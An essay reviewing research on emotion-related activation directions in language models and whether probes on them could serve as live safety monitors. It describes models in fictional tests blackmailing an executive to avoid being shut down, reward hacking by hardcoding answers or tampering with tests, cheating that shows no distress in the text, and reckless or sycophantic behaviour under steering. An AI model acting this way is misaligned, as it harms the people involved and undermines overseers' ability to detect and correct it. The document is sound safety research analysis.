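# Monitoring the internal states of AI models while they run in deployment

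## Why watch emotion-related directions?

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a series of layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some fixed patterns across these numbers stand for concepts, and researchers call such a pattern a direction or a vector. The more the activations resemble it, the higher the reading. A probe is a small classifier or formula that turns activations into a score for some property. A live monitor is a probe that runs while the model is serving a request, so that a score above a chosen threshold can trigger an action, such as a closer check.

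In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic on 2 April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found directions in the activations of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent concepts such as "desperate", "calm" and "angry". Pushing the activations along some of these directions changed how often the model blackmailed a fictional executive and how often it cheated on programming tests. The researchers call these effects "functional emotions" and take no position on whether the model feels anything.

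The paper proposes monitoring these directions live in only a few sentences near the end. The probes that measure these directions could run in real time, and a strong reading for desperation or anger could prompt extra scrutiny of the outputs, a referral to a human reviewer, or an intervention to calm the model's internal state. The experiments make the idea plausible, but the proposal includes no threshold or error rate.

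Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives the main argument for monitoring emotion-related directions. A watchlist of specific bad acts covers only those its writer thought of. Desperation can arise in many situations, so monitoring it might catch misbehaviour that nobody listed. The experiments lend this some support, since the same vector affected both blackmail and test-cheating, which have almost nothing in common as text.

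Emotion-related directions can be active in many kinds of situations, so monitoring them can also raise false alarms. Sofroniew and colleagues found the "desperate" vector intensely active when a test message described a plan to take an overdose that night and the model urged the user to call a crisis line. It was also active deep in a coding session, when the model noted in its reasoning that it had used 501,000 tokens. A desperation alarm might have fired in the first case even though the model was doing exactly what it should, whereas a watchlist entry for blackmail would not have.

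Anthropic also presents the reading as an early warning, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported it as a way to flag spikes before they turn into harmful actions. This use depends on the spikes coming before the actions, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the vectors matter at all. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by a Stanford neuroscience group, concludes that "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models, but it adds no new experiment.

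### How Anthropic extracted the vectors

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "calm" to "spiteful" and "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 itself wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice or a chef who reads a harsh review, for a total of about 205,000 stories. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what characters did, said and physically sensed. Without that rule, the method might have found little more than directions for the words themselves. To check the stories, the researchers read ten for each of thirty emotions.

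They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, at every layer. Within each story, they averaged over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion to get its typical activation pattern. Finally, they subtracted the mean across emotions from each pattern to remove what the stories share because they are all short fiction about people.

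One more step dealt with contamination. The model also wrote deliberately flat dialogues, in which a person asks an assistant for something and neither expresses any feeling. The researchers computed the principal components of the activations on these texts (the directions along which the activations vary most) and kept enough of them to explain half the variance. They then removed from each emotion vector whatever part of it lay along those components. For "desperate" the whole calculation is:

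v = m(desperate) − m(all emotions)

v′ = v − Σᵢ (v · uᵢ) uᵢ

Here m is an average activation and the uᵢ are the neutral components, each of length one. The reading at each token is the projection of its activations onto v′, which measures how far they point in that direction. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the clean-up removed some token-to-token noise and that their qualitative findings hold without it.

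Each layer has its own version of the vector. Most published readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the activations seem to represent, in abstract form, the emotion relevant to the upcoming words. One test suggests that the vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. As researchers raised the dose in a message about Tylenol to a life-threatening level, changing nothing else, the "afraid" reading before the model's reply rose and the "calm" reading fell.

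The vectors come from fiction about tenants and chefs, not from examples of an AI system under pressure. Applying them to the Assistant, the character the model plays when it answers users, is an extrapolation that needs its own evidence.

### What steering did to blackmail and cheating

A model trained on human writing unsurprisingly represents emotions. Steering tests whether these representations affect its behaviour. The researchers add a multiple of the emotion vector to the residual stream while the model runs, or subtract it, and measure how the behaviour changes.

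The steering strength is a fraction of the residual stream's usual size, measured at each layer as the average norm (geometric length) of the activations over a large dataset. A strength of +0.05 adds the emotion vector at 5% of that length, and −0.05 subtracts the same amount. The blackmail and cheating experiments used strengths from −0.1 to +0.1.

In the blackmail test, which builds on earlier Anthropic research, the model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email for a fictional consulting firm. Alex can send email and has a private scratchpad for reasoning. At 4:53 p.m., it learns from its inbox that the firm will wipe it at 5:00 and install a newer system, that only the chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, has the access needed to do this, and that Johnson is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Johnson in 22% of runs. In a typical run without blackmail, the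 model went through the inbox message by message in its scratchpad, concluded that the affair was a private matter, and sent no email.

The second experiment used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. The model can report that the requirements are impossible, or it can cheat, for instance by hardcoding the expected answers or tampering with the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. One of the tasks asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers, with a time limit of a ten-thousandth of a second for a list of 100,000. Python's built-in function takes about five times as long. The lists in the tests, however, all happen to be evenly spaced sequences, and a schoolbook formula gives the sum of such a sequence at once. Results for this task and for the blackmail scenario are available at the same strengths:

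| Steering | Blackmail, one scenario | Cheating, list-summing task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" +0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm" −0.05 | 66% | 100% |
| "Desperate" −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" +0.05 | 0% | 0% |

Across all seven tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" at −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. With "calm", it fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range. Most individual tasks followed this pattern, although their baseline cheating rates differed. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the rise with "desperate" as fourteen-fold, but that figure compares two steered models. The list-summing task better indicates the effect of adding desperation to an unsteered model, with cheating rising from 30% to 100%.

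Anthropic's shorter account gives 22% as the blackmail rate across a suite of scenarios, but the paper, which is more detailed, gives it as the rate in this scenario alone. More importantly, the blackmail tests used an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The final version never blackmails in this scenario because it shows so much evaluation awareness (signs that it has recognised a test as a test), so its record here is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real office.

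### Cheating with no visible emotion

The strongest support for reading a model's internals comes from the transcripts of the list-summing task. With "desperate" at +0.05, the model cheated every time, yet the transcript that Sofroniew and colleagues reproduce shows no agitation. The model starts with the built-in function, notes that the last test runs too slowly, looks at the test inputs and arrives at the formula, all in the tone of a competent engineer. If the first ten numbers are evenly spaced, the finished function applies the formula to the whole list, so a list that breaks the pattern later gets a wrong answer and no error message.

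Subtracting "calm" at the same strength led to just as much cheating on this task, but the reasoning read completely differently. It included outbursts in capitals ("WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."), a question about whether the point was to cheat, and a celebration when the tests passed. These outbursts became more common as the researchers steered harder.

A monitor that scanned the text for signs of distress would catch the second transcript and miss the first. If desperation can push a model towards cutting corners without showing in its words, then the text is an unreliable sign of the model's state, and reading that state directly could help.

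It is less clear how much the probe adds. Anthropic says only that the emotion was invisible "in some cases", which is an impression from reading transcripts, not a count. The cheating was visible even when the emotion wasn't. In the transcript where the model sounds composed, it writes that most of the test lists are arithmetic sequences, and its code openly exploits this. A reviewer who knew to look for functions tailored to the tests would have caught it without a probe. The probe is more useful in the situation described in the watchlist argument, where nobody knows in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

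### From a steered model to an ordinary one

In all of these experiments, the researchers induced desperation by steering the model. A probe for the same vector would necessarily read high in these runs, so a high reading there is not evidence that it would read high when an unsteered model cheats. In causal inference notation, steering estimates P(cheat | do(high desperation)), the chance of cheating when an experimenter forces the reading up. A monitor's usefulness depends on P(cheat | high desperation), the chance of cheating when the reading rises without intervention, and P(high desperation | cheat), the share of cheating runs that the alarm would catch. The first probability can be large while the other two are small. If most cheating has some other cause, a desperation alarm will miss most of it, even if steering with the vector strongly increases cheating.

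Another doubt is that steering at a strength of 0.05 may show the effects of extreme desperation, which may seldom occur in ordinary use. In a separate experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues measured the "blissful" and "hostile" readings on descriptions of 64 activities, from helping people to planning attacks. The readings lie between about −0.03 and +0.04. The table gives no unit, but their size suggests that they are on the same scale as the steering strengths. If so, a strength of 0.05 is about as large as the entire gap between the most and least blissful activities.

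Subtracting the desperation vector tests more directly than adding it whether desperation contributes to blackmail in normal runs. Subtraction cut the blackmail rate from 22% in the baseline runs, where no desperation had been added, to zero, which suggests that the desperation already present was contributing. But subtracting a fixed amount can push the reading far below zero, to values that normal runs may never reach. Adding the "happy" vector also lowered the blackmail rate, as did adding "sad", so part of the drop could come from disrupting a delicate chain of reasoning in almost any direction.

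The evidence from unsteered runs is correlational. The researchers wrote six variations of the blackmail scenario and ran each fifty times. The variations that led to the most blackmail also had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" readings, both on the prompt itself and just before the model's reply. This is encouraging, but there are only six data points. All fifty runs of a variation have the same text before the reply, so they also have the same readings up to then. Those readings can be used to distinguish a dangerous situation from a safer one, but not to predict which of the fifty runs will end in blackmail. Readings averaged over the replies showed a similar pattern, but these averages include the words of the blackmail itself, so they come too late to serve as an early warning.

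Two transcripts give some idea of when the "desperate" reading rises. In a list-summing run without steering, it started low, rose with each failed test, peaked as the model began considering a workaround, and fell once the workaround passed. In a blackmail run, it first jumped when the model read Johnson's message begging a colleague to keep quiet, which expressed someone else's desperation. It then stayed high while the model reasoned in its scratchpad about the approaching deadline and concluded that it was time to act. The model wrote the threatening email after that. A live monitor would have raised an alarm shortly before the threat, but it would also have raised one when the model was only reading Johnson's message.

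All of this makes desperation a reasonable candidate for a live monitor. To settle whether it would work, researchers would need to collect many unsteered runs, with and without misbehaviour, and measure how well the desperation reading just before the decisive step separates the two groups.

### Which vectors to watch

Sofroniew and colleagues name desperation and anger as examples of what to monitor, but their own results make anger an awkward choice. As they added more of the "angry" vector, blackmail rose to a peak at about +0.025 and then declined. At +0.1, the model skipped the threat and exposed Johnson's affair to the entire company in a furious email, which destroyed its leverage and so did not count as blackmail. Strongly subtracting the "calm" vector often had the same result. Part of the decline therefore reflects what the graders counted, not better behavior, and validating a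 monitor only against blackmail would miss the same kind of harm.

Nervousness has the opposite effect. Subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, and the model became confident and expressed almost no moral reservations. In one transcript, it concluded that using leverage for good ends is "strategic excellence". In unsteered runs that ended in blackmail, the model tended to voice some concern about the ethics. The warning sign for this vector would be a low reading, which an alarm set only for high values would miss.

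Steering toward happiness and steering toward sadness both reduced blackmail, so an overall score for how negative the model's state is would be a poor guide. Positive states are not always safe either. With the "blissful" vector at a much higher strength of 0.3, the model described defrauding elderly people of their savings as "a delightful and heartwarming activity".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model released only to selected partners, includes an analysis of the internal representations behind overly aggressive actions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of that analysis, vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" shortened the model's deliberation and increased destructive behaviour, while vectors for frustration and paranoia lengthened deliberation and reduced destructive behaviour. This is nearly the reverse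 of what "calm" did in Sonnet 4.5.

The two results need not conflict. A model resorts to blackmail or test-cheating when it faces an obstacle and runs out of honest options, and desperation fits that situation. A reckless action, such as deleting something without checking, requires only a lack of hesitation, not pressure. The nervousness result in Sonnet 4.5 is consistent with this. If this reading is right, a monitor for desperation covers failures under pressure but misses careless ones. Watching for too much calm would do little to fix that, because the "calm" vector is also active in many ordinary, measured replies.

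A narrower target may work better for some jobs. *Breaking Bad* (2026) used impossible tasks to study a "task badness" direction, roughly the representation that the current task is going badly, with tests on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. Steering along it could increase or decrease cheating, and the effect was strong compared with other vectors. At moderate strengths, the effect came from persistence. With the direction turned down, runs that did not cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they hit the submission limit, and the model's view of whether the task was possible changed little. The paper distinguishes this from mere desperation. For a coding assistant, "this is going badly" might be a better thing to watch. But each such refinement gives up some of the generality that made emotion vectors appealing, and a monitor made of many specific directions becomes another watchlist,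 of internal states instead of behaviours.

A direction can also be worth monitoring even if steering with it doesn't change the model's behaviour, because an alarm does not have to track a cause. Sofroniew and colleagues built a second family of vectors, which they call "emotion deflection" vectors, from dialogues in which a speaker has reason to feel one emotion but displays another. In one blackmail transcript, the "anger deflection" vector rose as the model drafted its threat in polite, professional language, while the ordinary "angry" vector stayed fairly low. Steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on blackmail rates, yet "anger deflection" might have been a better alarm than "angry" in that run. It might also raise false alarms, since the deflection vectors are active on some strongly positive prompts too, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

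Calming the model when an alarm sounds can cause problems of its own. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Sonnet 4.5 more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. In one test, a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model pushed back politely. With "loving" at +0.1 it encouraged the belief, and with "calm" at −0.1 it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist. Automatically steering towards "calm" might therefore prevent some blackmail but leave a delusion unchallenged in a different conversation. Strong steering carries a further risk, since *Breaking Bad* found that steering too far along the paper's own direction impaired the model and left it unable to recognise its failures.

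### Better training, and the model's own welfare

As well as helping to catch misbehaviour, such readings would show when emotion representations are active in real use, which Sofroniew and colleagues expect would help developers train better models. They have already examined transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. The "panicked" vector was active when an interface had frozen or the data contradicted itself, and the "hysterical" vector was active when the model kept rechecking a finished answer. Developers can use such findings to repair a broken training task, or to teach the model that a failing test is an ordinary event, which Anthropic suggests might reduce the amount of hacky code. Readings from deployment would extend the search for such problems to situations that no training task contains.

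Anthropic warns against penalising displays of negative emotion in training. The model might learn to mask the underlying representations instead of losing them, and this concealment could spread to other behaviour. Such a model would be harder to assess from its text, which strengthens the case for monitoring its internal states.

The other reason is moral. If a model might have experiences that matter, its developer has reason to find out whether they are bad. Anthropic is the most prominent advocate of acting on that possibility. In the Mythos Preview system card, it describes itself as "deeply uncertain" whether Claude has morally relevant experiences or interests, but argues that investigating is increasingly important. The card's welfare assessment draws on internal representations of emotion concepts, and an earlier Anthropic system card reported on emotion-related features during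 "answer thrashing", in which a model swings back and forth between answers. *Model Welfare*, a page from the same third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives a second motive that doesn't depend on whether models are conscious. Distress may cause misaligned action, as when representations of negative affect come before reward hacking. On that reasoning, welfare and safety monitoring would track some of the same signals.

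One argument for monitoring emotion activations is that they are "harder to fake" than a model's reports about itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, discusses this argument in his post *Opus 4.7 Part 3*. He distrusts the self-reports because he thinks Claude Opus 4.7 answers welfare questions as if it had been trained in how to answer them. The self-reports are also unstable. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5 put the chance that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally, at 41%, but gave between 15% and 35% when it had access to the draft system card and many internal documents.

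Anthropic looks for agreement between different measures. For Mythos Preview, it ran emotion probes on 450 questions about the model's own circumstances. *Emotion Probes*, also from the third-party summary, says that when probe readings, behaviour and self-reports agree, the assessment treats them all as modest evidence of something real.

The Sonnet 4.5 study shows why "modest" is the right word. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of the 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The "blissful" reading on an activity correlated with its score at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. So the emotion vectors help to produce the stated preferences. This means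 that a probe and a stated preference are not independent evidence, and we would expect them to agree whether or not the model experiences anything. Training can also change activations, since post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) shifted the emotion readings as well as the answers.

The study that introduced the vectors also gives the main reasons to doubt that they resemble human feeling. Human emotions involve bodily changes, such as in heart rate and hormones, and some theorists hold that emotions fundamentally result from bodily states. People feel from a single first-person point of view, whereas these vectors apply to the Assistant, the user and invented characters alike. Human moods also last, while the readings follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues do not treat this last difference as decisive, because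 a transformer, the kind of network behind these language models, can look back at earlier text and so may not need a lasting state. Still, a high "desperate" reading while a model writes about a novelist's drowning sailor probably does not indicate suffering, and a welfare monitor that counted it would be measuring the story's content rather than the model's welfare.

Monitoring for welfare can also be less extensive than monitoring for safety. A developer who wants to know whether a model is often in something like distress can run probes over a sample of stored conversations, or over a fixed set of questions as Anthropic did. Live readings are necessary only if someone intends to act during the conversation, for example by ending it or calming the model. Doing so across a deployment for the model's own sake would require more confidence in what the readings mean than anyone involved has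 claimed.

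## Does an emotion reading mean what it seems to mean?

A high "desperate" reading does not necessarily mean that the Assistant is desperate, because the emotion may belong to the user, a character in a story or the sender of an email. Readings also change from one phrase to the next, so a high reading may not indicate a lasting state.

### Readings change from phrase to phrase

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the emotion vectors as "locally scoped", meaning that a reading reflects the emotion relevant to the current phrase or to the words the model is about to write. They tested this with prompts that differ in only a word or a number. In one pair, a user says that things with their partner have been either really good or really hard lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the model's early layers, the "happy" readings differ at the changed word and hardly at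 all after it. In late layers, some difference persists through the party description and becomes large at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

Similarly, when a user writes that they are not feeling an emotion, the model's early layers still represent that emotion at the word that names it, and only the later layers cancel it. A monitor attached to an early layer would therefore give similar readings for "I'm not desperate" and "I'm desperate".

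Even the late layers don't seem to hold an emotion continuously. Another set of prompts described two people with different emotions and then referred back to each. At a word such as "her", the readings for that person's emotion rose again in the later layers. The model apparently retrieves the emotion when it is relevant, using attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. So the "desperate" reading could drop while the Assistant writes routine code and return when the deadline next comes up, even though the Assistant's situation hasn't changed.

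### The search for a lasting state

The vectors might be local only because of how the researchers built them, so they also looked for a direction that tracks a speaker's emotion all the time. They generated dialogues in which a preamble gives a character one of 15 emotions, and varied whether the character shows it. They trained a single classifier on activations from every kind of dialogue, holding back 10% of the data for testing. With 15 emotions, random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

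| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

These scores, including the 76% for hidden emotions, may overstate how useful the classifier would be for monitoring. The held-back dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues, so a classifier could score well by learning quirks of how a model writes such scenes. When Sofroniew and colleagues ran the classifier on a large collection of natural documents, its readings were very low, and the passages that scored highest had little discernible emotional content.

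They suspect that the classifier overfitted to its training data. If a lasting state does exist, they think the model represents it either nonlinearly, so no single direction would capture it, or implicitly in its keys and values. Attention stores these for each token so that the model can use them when processing later tokens. A probe on the residual stream could not detect an emotion stored there until the model retrieved it.

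A low desperation reading gives an operator weak reassurance, because it shows only that desperation is not relevant to the words the model is currently writing.

### Whose emotion is it?

To test whether the model represents the Assistant's emotions separately, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, giving each speaker a randomly chosen emotion. For every emotion they extracted four directions, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was. The direction for the Assistant's anger during the Assistant's turn closely resembled the one for the human's anger during the human's turn. The two directions for the listener's anger also resembled each other. But the speaker's and listener's directions were nearly at right angles, so a high reading on one gives almost no information about the other.

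The model therefore distinguishes "present speaker" from "other speaker", but Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotion representation specific to the Assistant. They got much the same directions when they replaced the two parties with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The original vectors, which come from stories, lie closer to the present-speaker directions, so they mostly track the emotion of whoever is talking. The researchers can't rule out having missed an Assistant-specific representation, but for now monitors have no known direction that specifically represents the Assistant's desperation.

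Some readings don't match any emotion that anyone has expressed. In another version of the Tylenol test, the user says they feel great and their pain is gone. When the dose is dangerous, the "terrified" reading rises on the user's cheerful words. The researchers interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation.

The blackmail scenario shows what this does to an alarm. Suppose r(t) is the "desperate" reading at token t, and the monitor raises an alarm when the highest reading anywhere in the conversation passes a threshold:

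max r(t) > threshold, over all tokens t

If the threshold is below the peak emotion reading on Kyle Johnson's plea to keep his affair quiet, the alarm goes off before the Assistant writes anything. It would also go off for an assistant that read the same inbox and did nothing wrong.

The obvious fix is to take the maximum only over tokens that the Assistant writes, which excludes Johnson's email. In this run, the warning would probably still come before the threat, because the reading stays high in the scratchpad.

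But the Assistant's own tokens can also express other people's emotions, as when it quotes the plea while summarising the inbox, translates a frightened letter, or writes a monologue for a desperate character in a novel. Since the vectors track the emotions of whoever is speaking, they offer no clear way to tell that monologue from the Assistant's own reasoning. An operator could exempt role-play from the alarm, but the alarm would then also miss a model that did real harm while playing a role. Ignoring the prompt also discards useful information, because the model may be more likely to misbehave when the prompt is full of desperate people.

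In transcripts from reinforcement learning, Sofroniew and colleagues found that most strong emotion activations came from text that was supposed to be emotional, such as role-play, or from material the model was reading. Restricting the monitor to Assistant tokens would exclude the reading material but not the role-play. The finding suggests that false alarms may be common, but it can't be used to estimate their rate, because the paper gives no proportions and training tasks may contain more role-play than a given deployment does.

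Some of the remaining activations did seem to reflect the Assistant's response to its situation, but they weren't necessarily signs of misbehaviour. The "angry" vector was active when the model refused to help design features that would exploit children's brain development. In a separate evaluation, it was active while the model reasoned about a request to get young, low-income players to spend more on a game with chance-based mechanics. The model refused that request too. Anger is one of the two emotions named in the monitoring proposal, but in these cases an anger alarm would flag the model for behaving well. The alarm might still be useful for flagging the user.

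### Peaks and averages

An alarm based on the single highest reading can also be triggered by a token that doesn't express the emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions from Google's Gemma 2 27B and examined where each one peaks in ordinary text. At least 52% of them peaked on tokens that express no concept of their own. Even when a document contained the vector's own emotion word, the peak landed on that word only 6.1% of the time. Some of the highlighted text for "desperate" was contracted negations, such as "can't" or "didn't".

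These peaks may not be errors, since earlier research found that language models gather the sentiment of a passage at neutral tokens such as punctuation marks. Hollowell also reports that readings are high across emotionally relevant stretches of text as a whole. But the peaks make it risky to act on a reading from a single token. An average over a passage should be steadier, and Anthropic's researchers used the mean over Assistant tokens to rank evaluation transcripts. In a coding session of half a million tokens, however, a few hundred with high desperation readings would barely change the average for the whole session. An average over a moving window of a few sentences seems a sensible compromise, although it would need testing.

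The coloured transcripts in the Sonnet 4.5 paper can also make peaks look clearer than they are. Each transcript has its own colour scale, which reaches full strength at the 99th percentile of activation in that transcript. A deep red on Johnson's plea therefore means that the reading is high compared with the rest of that conversation. It may still be no higher than the readings in thousands of harmless conversations, and a fixed threshold would work only if it were higher.

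### How much warning does a reading give?

The strongest quantitative evidence for early warning comes from emotion readings at the colon before the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 20 tokens in answer to each of eight prompts. Readings at the colon correlated with the average readings over the answer at r = 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. Squaring these correlations shows that the colon readings account for about 76% of the variation in the answer's average readings, and the end-of-message readings for about 35%. So the emotional tone of the model's first few words is largely settled by the time it starts to write.

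This result is narrower than it may sound. The researchers chose prompts where the user's emotion differs from the one they expected in the answer, so the end of the user's message was almost bound to be a poor guide to the answer's emotion. The test covers 20 tokens, whereas an agent may work for hours before it does something harmful. The test also predicts one emotion reading from another, not the quality of the answer. A model can prepare a worried tone and then give good advice, as when it urged the user who planned an overdose to call a crisis line.

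The study with six variations of the blackmail prompt comes closer to predicting behaviour, although Sofroniew and colleagues call its correlation between "desperate" readings and blackmail "not perfect". Some of the exceptions support the probe. A few outliers had very low "calm" readings in the reply but no blackmail, because the Assistant had instead emailed the whole company about the affair, which was more extreme.

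Readings taken before the reply are identical in all fifty runs of a variation, so they can only help predict differences between prompts, not between runs of the same prompt. A monitor could usefully send risky conversations for closer checks based on these readings. But if a prompt leads to blackmail in 22% of runs, the monitor would treat the 78% without blackmail the same way.

To separate those runs, the monitor needs readings taken from the reply before the harmful step. The Sonnet 4.5 paper shows such readings in individual transcripts, but its main text gives no detection rate or false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm) for any emotion vector.

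The closest test so far is in *Breaking Bad*, which tracks the "task badness" direction instead of an emotion vector. The direction came from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no examples of cheating. As a check, the model received messages saying that its fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the tests had taken M seconds. The reading rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, and did not respond comparably to the number of seconds.

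They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests and compared 48 runs in which it cheated with 48 in which it didn't. In the ten turns before the cheating, the reading rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the residual stream's norm, while in the honest runs it rose by 0.2%. The two groups' readings diverged about five turns before the model first tampered with a test, which would give a monitor time to act.

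The size of the rise distinguished cheating runs from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.77. If we pick one run of each kind at random, the cheating run shows the larger rise 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. I expect the signal to do slightly worse live, because the calculation looks back from the moment of cheating. A live monitor can't identify that moment in advance, so it has to check every turn, and each check could raise a false alarm.

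A fixed threshold does much worse. In 73% of the honest runs, the reading at some point reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs. In all the honest runs, the model was failing at an impossible task, so the figure would presumably be lower for ordinary work. But these are the runs that a monitor most needs to distinguish from cheating. For Qwen, the change in the reading within a run is more informative than its level.

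The reading also changes during a run. After Qwen tampered with the tests, it fell to 0.8%, close to its level on tasks that had honest solutions. In runs where Qwen failed honestly, it was still 5.6% at the final submission. A monitor that checked only the end of each run would therefore flag the honest failures and miss the cheating.

The pattern also varies between models. Gemma-4-31B showed a similar but smaller rise on the same kind of task. On a second benchmark, where the model could copy a competitor's work, Gemma's readings distinguished cheating runs from honest ones only at the moment of cheating. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on programming problems with a forbidden shortcut, readings distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure. The monitor would indicate that the model was struggling, which the failed tests already show.

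The steering results also may not fully apply to normal runs, because the natural rise before cheating in Qwen was only about a tenth of the strength used to steer it. The reported 0.77 is for task badness, so we can't assume that a "desperate" vector would match it.

### Replications on other models

A monitor for emotion vectors would be more credible if the vectors worked the same way in other models. Researchers have tried to reproduce the Sonnet 4.5 findings in several open models. The results are mixed, and some studies were much more careful than others.

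Hollowell's replication is the most thoroughly documented. Hollowell generated 205,200 new stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept every setting that Anthropic had disclosed, and changed only the model that processed the stories. The main axis of variation among the vectors was again valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). It correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Sonnet 4.5. The second axis, arousal (how intense an emotion is), matched human ratings about as well as in the original, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

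van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, also recovered valence in two smaller models, with peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. They used only nine stories per emotion. The layer made a big difference. In Apertus, valence appeared in the second half of the network, as in Sonnet 4.5. In Gemma, with the stories that Apertus wrote, it peaked at layer 16 of 42 and had almost vanished from the main axis by layer 18. A monitor that copied Anthropic's choice of a layer two-thirds of the way through would be looking in the wrong place. Arousal depended heavily on which model had written the stories.

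These results show that emotion vectors aren't unique to Claude, but they are weak evidence that monitoring would carry over to other models. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by how the vectors were arranged, and expected that even a simple model of word meanings might produce something similar. Hollowell confirmed much of this, finding that Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before any layer has processed it, already had a valence correlation of 0.48. A model can therefore have well-organised representations of emotions that have little influence on what it does.

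Two projects also tried steering. *Gemotions*, a self-published replication on a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B, repeated the blackmail scenario with 100 runs per condition. The unsteered model blackmailed in 86% of runs. Steering toward "desperate" raised this to 89%, steering away from "calm" raised it to 91%, and steering toward "calm" lowered it to 82%. The project presents these results as a demonstration of causal influence. The changes go in the expected directions, but even the largest gap, between 82% and 91%, falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The high baseline also leaves little room for an increase.

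*Gemotions* also found that "desperate" had the third-highest average reading of all 171 vectors on 5,000 samples of general text and another 5,000 of chat conversations. Most of that text can't have been about desperation. A raw reading therefore has no natural zero, so an operator would have to compare it with what is normal for that vector in that model.

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The vectors identified the intended emotion in 9 of 12 short scenarios that didn't name it. But steering had the opposite effect to the one it had in Sonnet 4.5. Adding emotions that went with preferred activities made Llama like those activities less. According to Hong, positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which lowered the average.

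I would not put much weight on that reversal. The effect was tiny: "content" lowered the score by 4.6 Elo points, whereas "blissful" had raised it by 212 in Sonnet 4.5. The report also shows signs of carelessness. It lists nine of eleven criteria as passed but names only one failure, and it gives cosine similarities, which measure how closely two directions align, of up to 2.0, although a cosine can't exceed 1.

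None of these four projects tested whether an emotion reading predicts misbehaviour in an unsteered run. They differ in layer, scale and possibly the sign of the effect, which suggests that each model would need its own validation before anyone relied on its readings. Each method of extracting the vectors may need validation too, since Hollowell cites research in which differences in implementation alone reduced the agreement between studies to almost nothing.

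### Emotions or situations?

Some critics doubt that these vectors represent emotions of the model. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) asks whether the evidence shows "functional valence", meaning states that play the role of pleasant or unpleasant feelings, whether or not the model is conscious of them. He accepts that researchers have found internal states that affect behaviour, but argues that the experiments don't distinguish functional valence from related things, such as a preference, a judgement that something is bad, the attribution of a feeling to somebody, or role-play.

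The attribution problem above makes this hard to dismiss. If the same vector is active for Johnson's panic and for the Assistant's reasoning, it may represent only that somebody in the text is desperate. Steering with the vector could still change behaviour, because a model continuing a desperate character's story will tend to write desperate actions.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Claude's emotion vectors with emotions in animals and humans. Human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas the vectors are consistent and discrete. Emotions in animals and humans also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. The article finds that Claude's vectors change its output without reorganising these processes.

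Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the vectors may work quite differently from human emotions, but they say the distinction "may not be important" for understanding the model's behaviour. I think that is mostly right for a monitor, because an alarm that reliably went off before blackmail would be useful whatever we called the thing it measured.

The emotional vocabulary does matter if it leads us to watch for the wrong thing. Peiris (2026) raises this concern in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggesting that the model mainly represents features of its situation, such as how many options it has left, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People use emotional language to describe situations, so a vector made from stories about desperate people would also pick up "few options and little time". If Peiris is right, the emotion vectors capture only part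 of what drives behaviour, and the monitor would miss anything at right angles to all 171 of them.

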